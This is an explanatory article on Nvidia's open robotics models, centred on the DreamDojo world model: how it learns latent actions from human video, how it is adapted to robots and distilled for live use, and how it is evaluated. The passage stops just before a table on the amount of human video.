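# DreamDojo and Nvidia's Open Robotics Models: What They Do and Why Nvidia Gives Them Away

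## Robot world models and Nvidia's robotics products

DreamDojo is a computer model that generates video predicting what will happen when a robot moves. Nvidia and researchers at eight universities released it in February 2026. Given a picture of a scene and a series of movements for a robot's arms and hands, it generates the frames that should follow, such as a gripper closing and an object lifting or slipping away. Gao, Liang and colleagues (*DreamDojo*, 2026) trained it mostly on 44,711 hours of egocentric video, which people film from their own point of view while doing a task, and then adapted it to particular robots with a much smaller amount of robot data.

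DreamDojo is one of several models that Nvidia publishes for "physical AI", its name for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, including in robots and self-driving vehicles. Anyone can download these models. Nvidia's main business is selling the chips and computers on which people train and run them.

### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the internet, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Potter (2026), who cites both figures in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that no public stock of robot data comes anywhere near this scale.

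Such data usually comes from teleoperation. A person uses controls to steer a robot through a task, such as pouring water from a pitcher, while a computer records the robot's state and the images from its cameras. During training, the model receives one moment of the recording and predicts the robot's next movement, for instance as a set of joint angles. The training program compares that prediction with what the robot did under human control and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. Researchers call this training method behavioural cloning.

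Teleoperation remains common because the recordings match what the robot's body can do. But every hour of recording occupies a robot and a person. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, so they do delicate handwork badly. As far as he understands, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Robots also wear out, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *GR00T N1*, the 2025 paper on Nvidia's first open model for humanoids, also describes real humanoid data as expensive and slow to collect, and treats this as one of the main obstacles to a general-purpose robot model.

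Recordings from one robot also transfer poorly to another, because each embodiment (a particular robot body, with its own joints, hands and range of movement) needs its own commands. The public collections are therefore small and narrow. Gao and colleagues list the ones that earlier world models had used, among them these five:

| Robot dataset | Hours | Skills | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 900 | 8 | 2 |
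| BridgeData V2 | 130 | 13 | 24 |
| Language-Table | 2,700 | not given | not given |
| DROID | 350 | 86 | 564 |
| AgiBot-World | 2,900 | 87 | 106 |

Together, the public robot datasets hold about 7,000 hours, or some 290 days of nonstop playback. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) converts the words and images behind large image-and-text models into time and gets on the order of 100,000 years. The conversion is rough, and companies have more robot data than the public sets contain, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

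The gap has not closed since. For GR00T 2, announced in November 2026, Nvidia used about 23,500 hours of teleoperated robot data, or less than three years of recording, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). The model also learned from about 403,000 hours of egocentric human video, which is far easier to get because a person with a camera can film ordinary work without a robot.

Goldberg (2025) argues in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, that "good old fashioned engineering" can close the gap. Most of Nvidia's products are instead tools for producing more experience for robots to learn from, or for getting more out of existing experience.

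### Simulators and learned world models

One way around the shortage is to let robots practise in software. In a conventional simulator, programmers describe the shape, weight and friction of each object, and a physics engine (a program that applies the laws of motion step by step) calculates what happens when objects push against one another. A simulated robot can fail repeatedly without breaking anything. Docca (2026) explains in *Practice Makes Precise*, on Nvidia's blog, that researchers can also run thousands of simulated robots in parallel.

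Simulation works well for walking and rolling. Handling objects is harder to simulate because cables bend, cloth folds and soft fruit gives way under a grip, and someone has to write rules for all of it. If the rules are inaccurate, a robot may learn a movement that succeeds in the simulator but fails in the real world, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. The Robot Report lists this gap as a common weakness of simulation, along with the heavy manual work of building the scenes. Physics engines are improving, and Docca shows one that models how a strawberry deforms between a robot's fingers.

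The alternative is to learn the behaviour of the world from recordings. A world model is a model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Gao and colleagues write this as

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ (in DreamDojo's case, a picture), $a_t$ is the action, and $p$ is a probability distribution over the states that could come next. The model draws one state from that distribution, then repeats the step from there. The definition uses probabilities because the same push can send a mango rolling one time and merely rock it the next.

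Developers don't have to write a physics engine or build 3D shapes for such a model. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia and one of DreamDojo's project leads, calls the approach "Simulation 2.0". The action in the formula is essential because, as Joel Jang, another of the project leads, writes in *world models for robotics*, a model that predicts video without it is "just a physics simulator you can observe but not steer".

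A world model that learns physics from data has no written rule to stop a banana from vanishing behind a bag or sinking into the table, so users have to check its predictions against real robots. Data shortages are also still a problem, because the model needs examples of what actions lead to, and robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations. A model trained only on good movements has little basis for predicting what a clumsy one will do. Gao and colleagues, who point out this limitation, found that existing video world models often failed to respond to movements outside the usual repertoire. DreamDojo uses a large amount of human video to try to fix this.

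The two approaches can work together. In *What Is NVIDIA's Three-Computer Solution for Robotics?*, a company blog post that Nvidia has since updated, Madison Huang (2024) recommends using Nvidia's Cosmos world models with Omniverse, the company's software for building 3D scenes, to generate synthetic training data.

### A robot putting fruit in a bag

Gao and colleagues tested DreamDojo with a task much like asking a robot at a table to pack a pear, a mango and a banana into an open bag.

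A **robot policy** is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. It takes in camera images, and usually joint positions, and outputs the next short series of movements, such as reaching forward, turning the wrist, and closing the gripper. It then repeats the process with new images.

A **world model** takes a picture of the table and a proposed movement and generates a picture of the result, without moving the robot. The new picture might show the mango in the gripper or on its side. Engineers can connect the world model to the policy in a loop. The policy proposes a movement, the world model generates the resulting view, and the policy uses that view in place of a camera image to propose the next movement. After about a minute, a person can look at the generated video and count the fruit in the bag to estimate how well the policy will perform. This is called policy evaluation,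 and it needs no robot once the world model is ready.

Policies come in several designs, two of which matter for Nvidia's products. A **vision-language-action model** is a policy built on a model trained on images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Its advantage is broad knowledge of what things are. If the instruction mentions a starfruit, the policy may pick out the right object even though no robot recording includes one, because the underlying model was trained on many pictures of starfruit from the web.

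Recognising an object does not help a robot much with handling it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can follow the instruction to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it has learned to move objects and can recognise the singer. The same kind of policy fails to untie a shoelace if its robot data contains no examples of that task. The paper attributes this weakness to training on still images, which show a shoelace but not how it comes loose. At the fruit table, the equivalent problem would be holding open a limp bag.

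A **world action model** is a policy built on a video-predicting model. It predicts future states and actions together, such as a short video of the gripper carrying the mango into the bag and the movements that go with it. Ye and colleagues split the problem into two parts, predicting what the scene will look like next and working out which movements would bring that about. Their model learns both at once. The hope is that a model trained on many videos of things falling, folding and sliding will need fewer robot recordings to learn a new movement. Ye and colleagues work at Nvidia and are arguing for their own design, but *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of policy in the same way.

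World models and world action models both produce video. A world model needs a policy or a person with a controller to supply the actions, whereas a world action model produces the actions itself, so it can run a robot.

Nvidia also uses "world model" more loosely than the formula above allows. Cosmos-Predict2.5, the model DreamDojo is built on, predicts video from text and starting images. Gao and colleagues added the robot's actions as an input.

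### Nvidia's software and the computers it sells

Isaac Lab is Nvidia's open-source framework for training robots in simulation, by trial and error or by imitation. Newton is an open-source physics engine that Isaac Lab can use to calculate how simulated objects move, touch and bend. Cosmos is Nvidia's family of open world models, which developers use to generate, predict and reason about physical scenes. GR00T is Nvidia's family of open robot policies, which it first aimed at humanoids.

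All of this software needs computing power, and Nvidia sells it for three different places. Huang describes them as three computers.

The first is the data centre, where developers train models on Nvidia's DGX supercomputers. They can train a robot model from scratch, or start from Cosmos or GR00T and do only the post-training, further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular robot or task. Post-training alone saves most of the expense but still requires the kind of hardware Nvidia sells.

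Simulation and synthetic data generation run on workstations and RTX PRO servers, though the same servers can also be used for training. According to NVIDIA's *RTX PRO Server* page, their graphics chips handle every robot development workload. In October 2026 Nvidia also released three open workflows, which are free software instructions for using the DGX Station, a workstation it sells. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026), the workflows are for improving a GR00T model by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), teaching dexterous skills, and post-training Cosmos to produce synthetic data.

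The last computer is on board the robot. A robot about to drop a pear has to process its sensor data and react within milliseconds, and Nvidia makes its Jetson computers for this job. According to Robotics 24/7's *NVIDIA adds new Jetson Thor computers to advance mainstream robotics* (2026), Nvidia added two more modules, the T2000 and T3000, to its current Jetson Thor line in July 2026. Agile Robots plans to combine Nvidia's free and paid parts in the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid for researchers that it plans to sell from early 2027. The robot stands 1.4 metres tall and weighs 40 kilograms, and 凤凰网 reports that it will come with GR00T already set up and a Jetson Thor on board.

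### Main releases

- **January 2025:** Cosmos, the first of the open world models.
- **March 2025:** GR00T N1, a vision-language-action model for humanoid robots.
- **Late 2025:** Cosmos-Predict2.5, the video model that became DreamDojo's starting point.
- **February 2026:** DreamDojo.
- **June 2026:** Cosmos 3, a new generation of the Cosmos family.
- **July 2026:** Cosmos 3 Edge ("edge" is the industry's word for computing on the device itself).
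- **November 2026:** GR00T 2, a world action model built on Cosmos. Nvidia announced it on 9 November and planned to publish the weights (the model's trained parameters) and code in December.

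## How DreamDojo is built and trained

To learn what each action leads to, a world model needs a record of the actions. A video of someone packing a bag shows where each object went but doesn't record the commands that moved the person's hands. Most of DreamDojo's design is meant to make up for this missing record. Gao and colleagues first trained a separate model to infer an action from each pair of neighbouring video frames. They then trained the world model on human video with the inferred actions as input, retrained it on the real commands of particular robots, and made a faster version that can run live.

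### The human video

The video comes from three collections. The smallest, In-lab, holds 55 hours that people recorded at a table in the researchers' laboratory. They wore motion-capture gloves and trackers that recorded their hand movements, which the researchers can convert into commands for the GR-1, a humanoid robot made by Fourier. EgoDex, a public dataset, adds 829 hours of people handling household objects while wearing Apple's Vision Pro headset, which recorded the 3D positions of their hands and fingers.

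DreamDojo-HV (for "human videos") supplies the other 43,827 hours. The researchers crowdsourced this in-house collection in homes, factories, shops, schools and offices. Its 1.135 million recordings average just over two minutes, and most show a multi-step task. Each comes with a text description of the task but no measurements of the hands.

The training program does not draw clips in proportion to the hours. It draws from In-lab, EgoDex and DreamDojo-HV in the ratio 1:2:10, so one clip in every 13 comes from In-lab. That makes 7.7% of the training clips, from a collection with 0.12% of the hours. Over the whole of this stage the model saw about 143 million clips, which works out as follows:

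| Collection | Hours | Share of hours | Share of training clips | Clips drawn per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-lab | 55 | 0.12% | 7.7% | 56 |
| EgoDex | 829 | 1.9% | 15.4% | 7.4 |
| DreamDojo-HV | 43,827 | 98.0% | 76.9% | 0.7 |

An hour of In-lab video therefore counted about 80 times as much as an hour of DreamDojo-HV. A likely reason is that the In-lab recordings show hands working on a table at close range, which is what the robots mostly do. But the weighting means that nearly a quarter of the training clips came from six scenes, one in In-lab and five in EgoDex.

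The mixture is still much broader than any robot dataset, though some of the paper's comparisons are generous. The mixture does have about 15 times as many hours as AgiBot-World, the largest robot collection. Gao and colleagues also claim 2,000 times more scenes than earlier datasets, but that figure counts every DreamDojo-HV recording as a separate scene. Elsewhere they give 9,869 unique scenes, about 17 times as many as the robot dataset DROID has. They claim 96 times more skills, but their own table lists 6,015 skills against 87 for AgiBot-World, which is 69 times as many. A GPT model estimated the 6,015 from the text descriptions.

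### Inferring an action from two frames

Gao and colleagues tried ignoring the missing actions and training a model on such video only to predict what comes next. The model learned some physics, but it benefited less when they later gave it robot commands, because it had never connected a change in the picture with a cause.

Another way is to estimate hand positions from video with software such as HaMeR. Such software has trouble when an object hides the hand or the camera moves, and it leaves out the arms and legs. Detailed data on human fingers may also be of little use to a robot with a two-pronged gripper.

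DreamDojo uses latent actions instead. A latent action is a short list of numbers, inferred from two video frames, that stands for whatever action changed the first into the second. The method comes from *AdaWorld* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier world model with the same lead author that was trained mostly on video games and robot recordings. DreamDojo's version has 700 million parameters and describes each action with 32 numbers.

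The latent action model consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives two consecutive frames and outputs the 32 numbers. The decoder receives the earlier frame and the 32 numbers, and predicts the later frame. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. Nobody has to label the video, because the real later frame serves as the correct answer.

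Suppose the two frames show a hand reaching for a red mug on a wooden table. At the model's resolution of 320 by 240 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each frame consists of 230,400 numbers. The encoder can pass on only 32, which is too few to copy the later frame. But the decoder already has the earlier frame, with the mug, the table and the hand in it, so it needs only the change, which is that the hand has moved to the right and the fingers have opened. Training pushes the 32 numbers towards describing this movement because repeating details such as the mug's colour would not improve the decoder's picture. For the same reason, a hand that moves right and opens over a steel sink should produce a similar list of numbers.

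Engineers call this narrow passage an information bottleneck. The training objective has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}^{pred}_{\theta,\phi}(f^{t+1}) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(\hat{a}\mid f^{t:t+1})}\log p_\theta(f^{t+1}\mid \hat{a}, f^t) \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(\hat{a}\mid f^{t:t+1})\,\|\,p(\hat{a})\big)$$

Here $f^t$ and $f^{t+1}$ are the earlier and later frames, $\hat{a}$ is the latent action, $q_\phi$ is the encoder, and $p_\theta$ is the decoder. With the signs as written, training maximizes the expression.

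- The first term is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder, given the earlier frame and the latent action, assigns a high probability to the later frame that the camera really recorded.
- The second term is a penalty. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output lies from a fixed reference $p(\hat{a})$, normally a bell curve centred on zero.
- The weight $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts.

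The penalty is necessary because 32 numbers with unlimited decimal places could still hold a lot of information. For each number, the encoder gives a mean and a spread, and the program draws a random value from that range, so any detail finer than the spread is lost. The penalty limits how much detail gets through by discouraging the encoder from making the spreads very narrow.

Choosing $\beta$ is a compromise. In *AdaWorld*, Gao and colleagues found that the full-strength penalty left the latent actions too crude to express many movements. A low $\beta$ made the actions easier to tell apart, but the same action looked less similar in different environments, which defeats the purpose. They settled on 0.0002. DreamDojo uses 0.000001, 200 times smaller. The two values aren't strictly comparable because the models use images of different sizes, but the change suggests that DreamDojo's latent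 actions carry more detail about each movement and that the model relies more on the limit of 32 numbers to keep the background out.

The bottleneck isolates the largest predictable change between two frames, which is not always an action. The method relies on the person or robot causing most of the change in most interactive video. If someone else walks through the picture, or a lamp comes on, some of the 32 numbers will probably describe that. When the camera is on the person's head, a small turn of the head shifts nearly every pixel. Gao and colleagues report that the numbers mainly capture the person's actions in egocentric video. As examples, they show frame pairs from different datasets with the most similar latent actions, in which humans and robots make the same movement in very different surroundings. Because these examples were selected, they don't show how often such matches occur.

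Latent actions can also be chosen from a fixed set of codes. Genie, a world model that Google DeepMind trained on video games, sorts every change into one of eight codes, which suits a game with a few buttons. A robot's hand can move by any amount in many directions at once, so DreamDojo uses continuous numbers. In *AdaWorld*, Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches by extracting the actions from one video, applying them to the first frame of another, and asking four volunteers whether the action had carried over. They judged that it had in 70.5% of robot video pairs with continuous actions and 3.5% with eight codes. For videos of everyday human actions, the figures were 61.5% and 21.5%. A larger set of codes might have done better, so the test does not show how much of the difference came from using continuous numbers.

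DreamDojo's latent action model learned from the three collections of human video and from Nvidia's recordings of four robots, so that one set of numbers could describe both human and robot movements. During training, the program randomly used every frame or only every second, third or fourth, to expose the model to both slow and fast changes.

Like a world model, this model's decoder predicts the next frame from the current one and an action, but it produces each frame in a single pass, and the result is coarse. In *AdaWorld*, Gao and colleagues report that the picture deteriorated badly after several steps when they used such a decoder as a world model. DreamDojo's world model therefore uses only the encoder's output and generates frames with a much stronger video model.

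### From video generator to world model

That video model is Cosmos-Predict2.5. Nvidia trained it on about 200 million video clips and released it in two sizes, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, according to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). DreamDojo comes in the same two sizes.

Cosmos-Predict2.5 is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and turns it into video in a series of small steps. It works on a compressed version of the video to reduce computation. A component called a tokenizer packs every four frames into one compressed frame and unpacks them at the end.

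The model learns to remove noise by a method called flow matching. The training program takes a clean piece of compressed video $\mathbf{x}$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = (1-t)\,\mathbf{x} + t\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from the video to the noise, and the direction of that line is $\mathbf{v}_t = \epsilon - \mathbf{x}$, which researchers call the velocity. The network $\mathbf{u}$ sees only the mixture, the value of $t$, and the conditions $\mathbf{c}$, such as the first picture and the actions. It has to predict the velocity, and the loss is the squared error:

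$$\mathcal{L}_{flow}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},\epsilon,\mathbf{c},t}\,\big\|\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}_t,t,\mathbf{c};\theta)-\mathbf{v}_t\big\|^2$$

An example with a single number shows how this recovers a picture. If the clean value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4, and they are mixed half and half, the network receives 0.2 and the correct velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. *Solaris* (2026), a paper on a Minecraft world model, gives the formula for recovering the clean value, which is the mixture minus $t$ times the velocity. Here $t$ is 0.5, so the result is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. In practice the network's estimate from a very noisy mixture is poor, so the program moves only part of the way, gets a new estimate, and repeats. DreamDojo takes 35 such steps.

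Gao and colleagues made three changes to turn this video generator into a model that responds to actions.

**Relative actions.** Robot recordings usually give each joint's absolute position. DreamDojo takes these positions in groups of four and subtracts the first position in each group from all four. If an elbow moves through 70, 72, 74 and 76 degrees, the model receives 0, 2, 4 and 6. It receives the same numbers if the elbow makes the same movement starting at 20 degrees. The model therefore has a smaller range of inputs to learn and can apply what it learned from one starting position to others.

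Each compressed frame in DreamDojo stands for four ordinary frames, and the model attaches to it only the four actions that belong to those frames. Giving the network all of a clip's actions as one long input would make it harder to learn which action caused which change, since the second frame, for example, cannot depend on what the hand does at the twelfth. Some information about later actions can still reach earlier frames indirectly, because the network compares all the compressed frames of a clip with one another. In a test that added the three changes one after another, this one improved the predictions most.

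**A loss for the change between frames.** The flow matching loss treats each compressed frame separately. The additional loss, which the paper calls the temporal consistency loss, compares the differences between neighbouring frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_{temporal}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\big\|(z^{i+1}-z^i)-(v^{i+1}-v^i)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of compressed frames, $z^i$ is the predicted velocity for frame $i$, and $v^i$ is the correct one. Take three frames with one value each. If the prediction is too high by 0.1 in every frame, the squared errors add up to 0.03, and the temporal loss is zero because the differences between frames are right. If the errors are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, the squared errors still add up to 0.03, but the temporal loss is 0.08. In a video, the first kind of error might make a mug slightly too bright throughout, while the second would make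 it flicker. A model that has to predict movement should avoid the flicker first. The final objective adds the two losses, with the temporal one at a tenth of its full weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{final}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{flow}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{temporal}(\theta), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

In the example, the totals come to 0.030 for the steady error and 0.038 for the flickering one.

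DreamDojo feeds actions into the network through a signal that Cosmos-Predict2.5 already used. This signal encodes how noisy the input is, and every layer uses it to rescale and shift its internal values. A small additional network converts each chunk of actions into a list of numbers of the same length, which is added to the signal. The last layer of this small network starts with only zeros, so at first the actions have no effect and the model behaves exactly as Cosmos-Predict2.5 did. The actions' influence grows during training. Gao and colleagues found that starting this way improved the model's physics, presumably because random action signals would have disrupted what the video model had already learned.

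### One clip through the model

Take a clip of 13 frames in which a person lifts a cup from a table. During pretraining, the program handles it in this order:

1. The latent action encoder compares frame 1 with frame 2, frame 2 with frame 3, and so on up to frames 12 and 13. This gives 12 latent actions of 32 numbers each.
2. The tokenizer turns the 13 frames into four compressed frames. The first contains frame 1 alone, and the others contain frames 2 to 5, 6 to 9, and 10 to 13.
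3. The program groups the 12 actions into three chunks of 128 numbers and attaches each chunk to the compressed frame whose changes it describes.
4. It leaves the first compressed frame clean, as the starting picture, and mixes noise into the other three.
5. The network predicts the velocity of the noisy frames from the starting picture and the actions. The text prompt, which Cosmos-Predict2.5 would normally use, stays empty, so no sentence gives away that the person is lifting a cup.
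6. The program calculates the combined loss and adjusts the network's parameters slightly.

Each training step processes 1,024 clips like this, and pretraining takes 140,000 steps.

The bottleneck also has to be narrow for the world model to learn properly, because the encoder that produces the latent actions has already seen the frames the world model is supposed to predict. If the 32 numbers contained a detailed preview of the next frame, the world model could learn to copy that preview in the first step and would learn little about cups. It would then fail once a robot's joint angles replaced the latent actions, since joint angles contain no preview.

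When the finished model makes a prediction, it has no later frames to compress, so it starts with one picture, 12 actions and pure noise. After 35 steps it has produced 12 new frames. To continue, it uses the last of these as the next starting picture, which is its only information about the past. If the person's hand hides the cup in that picture, the next 12 frames may not show the cup. The model also handles only one camera view at a time, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation because the best robot policies use several cameras.

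### Adapting the model to a robot

After pretraining, DreamDojo responds to latent actions, which no robot uses, so post-training teaches it the commands of one robot. Gao and colleagues show results for the humanoids GR-1 and G1, a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot, and a robot arm called YAM.

The first layer of the small action network takes lists of 32 numbers, but a robot's commands come in a different size, so Gao and colleagues replace that layer with a new one that starts from random values. They then update every parameter in the model by training on clips from the robot's own recordings. Each clip again has 13 frames and 12 actions, and the actions are the real joint commands in relative form. At about ten frames per second, a clip covers about 1.2 seconds.

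Jim Fan, quoted by The Decoder, said the two training stages separate "how the world looks and behaves" from "how this particular robot actuates". That fairly describes the purpose of each stage, but nothing in the network keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart. Post-training can overwrite anything the model learned from human video, including the behaviour of objects that never appear in the robot's recordings. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied in depth how to preserve that knowledge, and suggest trying other fine-tuning methods.

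*AdaWorld* adapted its model more gradually for a driving dataset. Gao and colleagues first trained only a small network to translate real commands into latent actions, which took under 30 seconds on one chip, and then fine-tuned the whole model. The model therefore began fine-tuning with roughly the right response to each command.

The same paper offers some of the clearest evidence that learning with latent actions makes adaptation easier. The researchers fine-tuned two world models for 500 steps on scenes from simple video games and used them to plan moves. The model that had learned with latent actions reached the goal in 57% of attempts, compared with 26% for the model that had learned from the same video without actions, which was no better than random moves. Planning with the game itself instead of a world model reached the goal in 81% of attempts. These games have only four possible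 moves, though, so they are much simpler than controlling a humanoid's hands.

### Making it fast enough to use live

The post-trained model has two drawbacks for steering a virtual robot by hand. It needs 35 passes through a large network to produce each block of 12 frames. It also generates those frames together, with later frames influencing earlier ones, so it needs all 12 actions before it can show the result of the first.

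Gao and colleagues deal with both by distillation, training a fast model (the student) to imitate a slower one (the teacher). The student starts as a copy of the teacher but takes 4 denoising steps instead of 35. Each of the student's compressed frames can draw only on itself and earlier ones, within a window of 12 ordinary frames, so the student can produce video in order, four frames at a time.

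A model that works this way builds on its own mistakes. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem, which researchers call exposure bias, and proposes the remedy that DreamDojo uses. In ordinary training, a video model predicts each new frame from real earlier frames. In use, it predicts from frames it has just generated, which contain small errors that were absent from the training frames. If the edge of a gripper is blurred in one frame, the gripper becomes more blurred in the next ones, and eventually the picture is no longer coherent.

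The remedy is to let the model generate video from its own output during training as well, and then to judge the whole video. Huang and colleagues tested this by having models generate one compressed frame at a time instead of three, which gives errors more chances to build up. A model trained on real earlier frames fell from 83.6 to 80.3 on VBench, a standard benchmark for generated video, while the model trained on its own output fell only from 84.31 to 84.26.

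DreamDojo's distillation begins with a warm-up, because a student that has just lost most of its denoising steps produces poor video. The teacher generates 10,000 examples, and the program records the path from noise to finished video for each. The student sees a noisy point $x_t$ on such a path and has to jump straight to the end, $x_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{warmup} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\,\big\|G_{student}(x_t,t)-x_0\big\|^2$$

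At this point the earlier frames that the student sees still come from the teacher. In the main stage they come from the student itself. The program can no longer compare the result with a correct video frame by frame, since the student's video has gone its own way. It asks instead whether the student's videos, taken together, look like the teacher's. Two further diffusion models help to answer this. One, based on the teacher, estimates in which direction a noisy video would have to change to look more like the teacher's work. The other, trained on the student's output, does the same for the student's. The difference between the two directions shows how to correct the student:

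$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{distill} = -\mathbb{E}_{z,t}\Big[\big(s_{real}(x_t,t)-s_{fake}(x_t,t)\big)\frac{dG_{student}}{d\theta}\Big]$$

Here $s_{real}$ and $s_{fake}$ are the two estimated directions, $z$ is the noise the student starts from, and the last factor measures how the student's video changes when its parameters $\theta$ change. If the two directions match, the correction is zero.

Gao and colleagues describe the loss behind this gradient as $D_{KL}(p_{teacher}\,\|\,p_{student})$, but the gradient is that of $D_{KL}(p_{student}\,\|\,p_{teacher})$, as Huang and colleagues write it. This second form strongly penalises the student for videos that the teacher would hardly ever produce, but only weakly for leaving out things that the teacher produces now and then. That is a sensible choice for a film clip. In a robot simulator, however, the occasional outcomes include fumbles and dropped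 fruit. Gao and colleagues didn't measure whether the student produces these as often as the teacher does, which would be useful to know.

Generating whole videos during training uses a lot of memory, so Self Forcing corrects only one denoising step for each part of the video and treats all the earlier parts as fixed. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) points out that the student therefore learns each part only from that part's own local calculation. It learns to cope with a flawed earlier frame, but gets no signal to improve that frame for the sake of later ones. Huang and colleagues had already warned that this could make long-range connections harder to learn.

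They also found that quality still dropped in videos much longer than those the model had generated in training. To address this, DreamDojo adds longer generation during training. The teacher handles 13 frames at a time, but the student generates between 13 and 49, and the program calculates the loss on the last 13. The student therefore practises on frames that already contain errors accumulated over several seconds. Gao and colleagues tested it for 600 frames, or one minute, which is still 12 times longer than anything it had generated in training. Some of the deterioration may also have other causes. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) reports that researchers have seen colours shift and pictures blur even in models that trained on their own output.

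The student runs about four times faster than the teacher, at close to 11 frames per second. The speedup is smaller than the cut from 35 steps to 4 because the student generates fewer frames at a time. Its 4 steps produce 4 frames, or one step per frame, while the teacher's 35 steps produce 12 frames, or about three steps per frame. Each of the student's steps also takes less computation because it handles a shorter piece of video. The smaller blocks let a person steering the virtual robot change course every four frames instead of every twelve. The student also uses up to 12 earlier frames as context, compared with one for the teacher, so it can bring back an object that was briefly out of sight.

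### Computing

Gao and colleagues trained the world model on H100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. They used 256 of them for pretraining, 128 for post-training and 64 for distillation:

| Stage | H100 chips | Steps | Examples per step | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent action model | not given | 400,000 | 256 | 102 million |
| Pretraining on human video | 256 | 140,000 | 1,024 | 143 million |
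| Post-training on a robot | 128 | 50,000 | 512 | 26 million |
| Distillation, warm-up | 64 | 10,000 | 256 | 2.6 million |
| Distillation, main stage | 64 | 3,000 | 64 | 192,000 |

The total computation used in training depends on the number of chips, how long each stage ran, and the size of the model. The 14-billion-parameter model went through the same number of pretraining steps as the 2-billion-parameter one, but each step takes roughly seven times as much computation. Gao and colleagues used the smaller model for the distillation experiments.

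Distillation takes little compute by comparison. Huang and colleagues needed only about an hour and a half on 64 H100s for the main stage of distilling a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Post-training takes more. Its robot dataset can be small, but the default recipe repeats the data until the model has processed 26 million clips, almost a fifth as many as in pretraining.

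## What DreamDojo's tests show

Most of DreamDojo's tests are replays. A robot performs a task on camera, and the world model has to generate the rest of the video from the first frame and the recorded commands. Gao and colleagues then compare the generated frames with the real ones. They ran these tests mainly with the GR-1 humanoid, after post-training the model on recordings of that robot.

They wanted to find out whether the human video had taught the model things that the robot recordings could not. So they gathered objects like those in the human videos and had GR-1 handle them in the same ways, using objects and actions absent from its training data. This produced three test sets, one for each human collection: In-lab Eval, EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval. A fourth, Counterfactual Eval, contains movements that robot datasets usually leave out, such as patting a toy or reaching for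 an object and missing it. Most of these tests use 100 videos of about five seconds, scored in three ways:

- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures the average error per pixel, in decibels. Higher is better.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Identical pictures score 1.
- **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in the two pictures. Identical pictures score 0, so lower is better.

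DreamDojo's PSNR scores lie around 20 dB. If pixel values run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, so 20 dB means a typical error of a tenth of the brightness range. A gain of 0.1 dB lowers the squared error by about 2%.

None of the three measures records whether the mango ended up in the bag. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026), which uses the same measures for another robot model, warns that neighbouring frames can share a lot of static content, so a model can earn much of its score by reproducing things that don't move, such as the table. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, says visual realism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful world model.

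### What the human video adds

Gao and colleagues first tested the latent actions. They pretrained models with different kinds of action input for 50,000 steps on one collection of human videos, then post-trained each for 25,000 steps on GR-1 recordings. One kind of input was recorded hand movements, which came from gloves in In-lab and from the Vision Pro headset in EgoDex.

| Pretraining | In-lab Eval, PSNR | In-lab Eval, LPIPS | EgoDex Eval, PSNR | EgoDex Eval, LPIPS |
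|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.576 | 0.222 | 19.952 | 0.219 |
| Human video without actions | 20.797 | 0.222 | 19.924 | 0.222 |
| Human video with latent actions | 20.913 | 0.219 | 20.344 | 0.214 |
| Human video with recorded hand movements | 20.960 | 0.219 | 20.474 | 0.211 |

Latent actions need no special equipment and came close to the recorded movements, with 88% of their PSNR gain on In-lab Eval and 75% on EgoDex Eval. Gao and colleagues call the benefit of video without actions marginal. That is fair for EgoDex Eval, where PSNR fell slightly, but on In-lab Eval such video delivered more than half of the gain. The evidence for latent actions therefore comes mainly from EgoDex Eval. All the differences are small, and the paper gives no error margins, so it's hard to know which would appear again in a second training run.

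The next test varied the amount of human video. Again, each model had 50,000 steps of pretraining, if any, and 25,000 of post-training. The scores are in PSNR:

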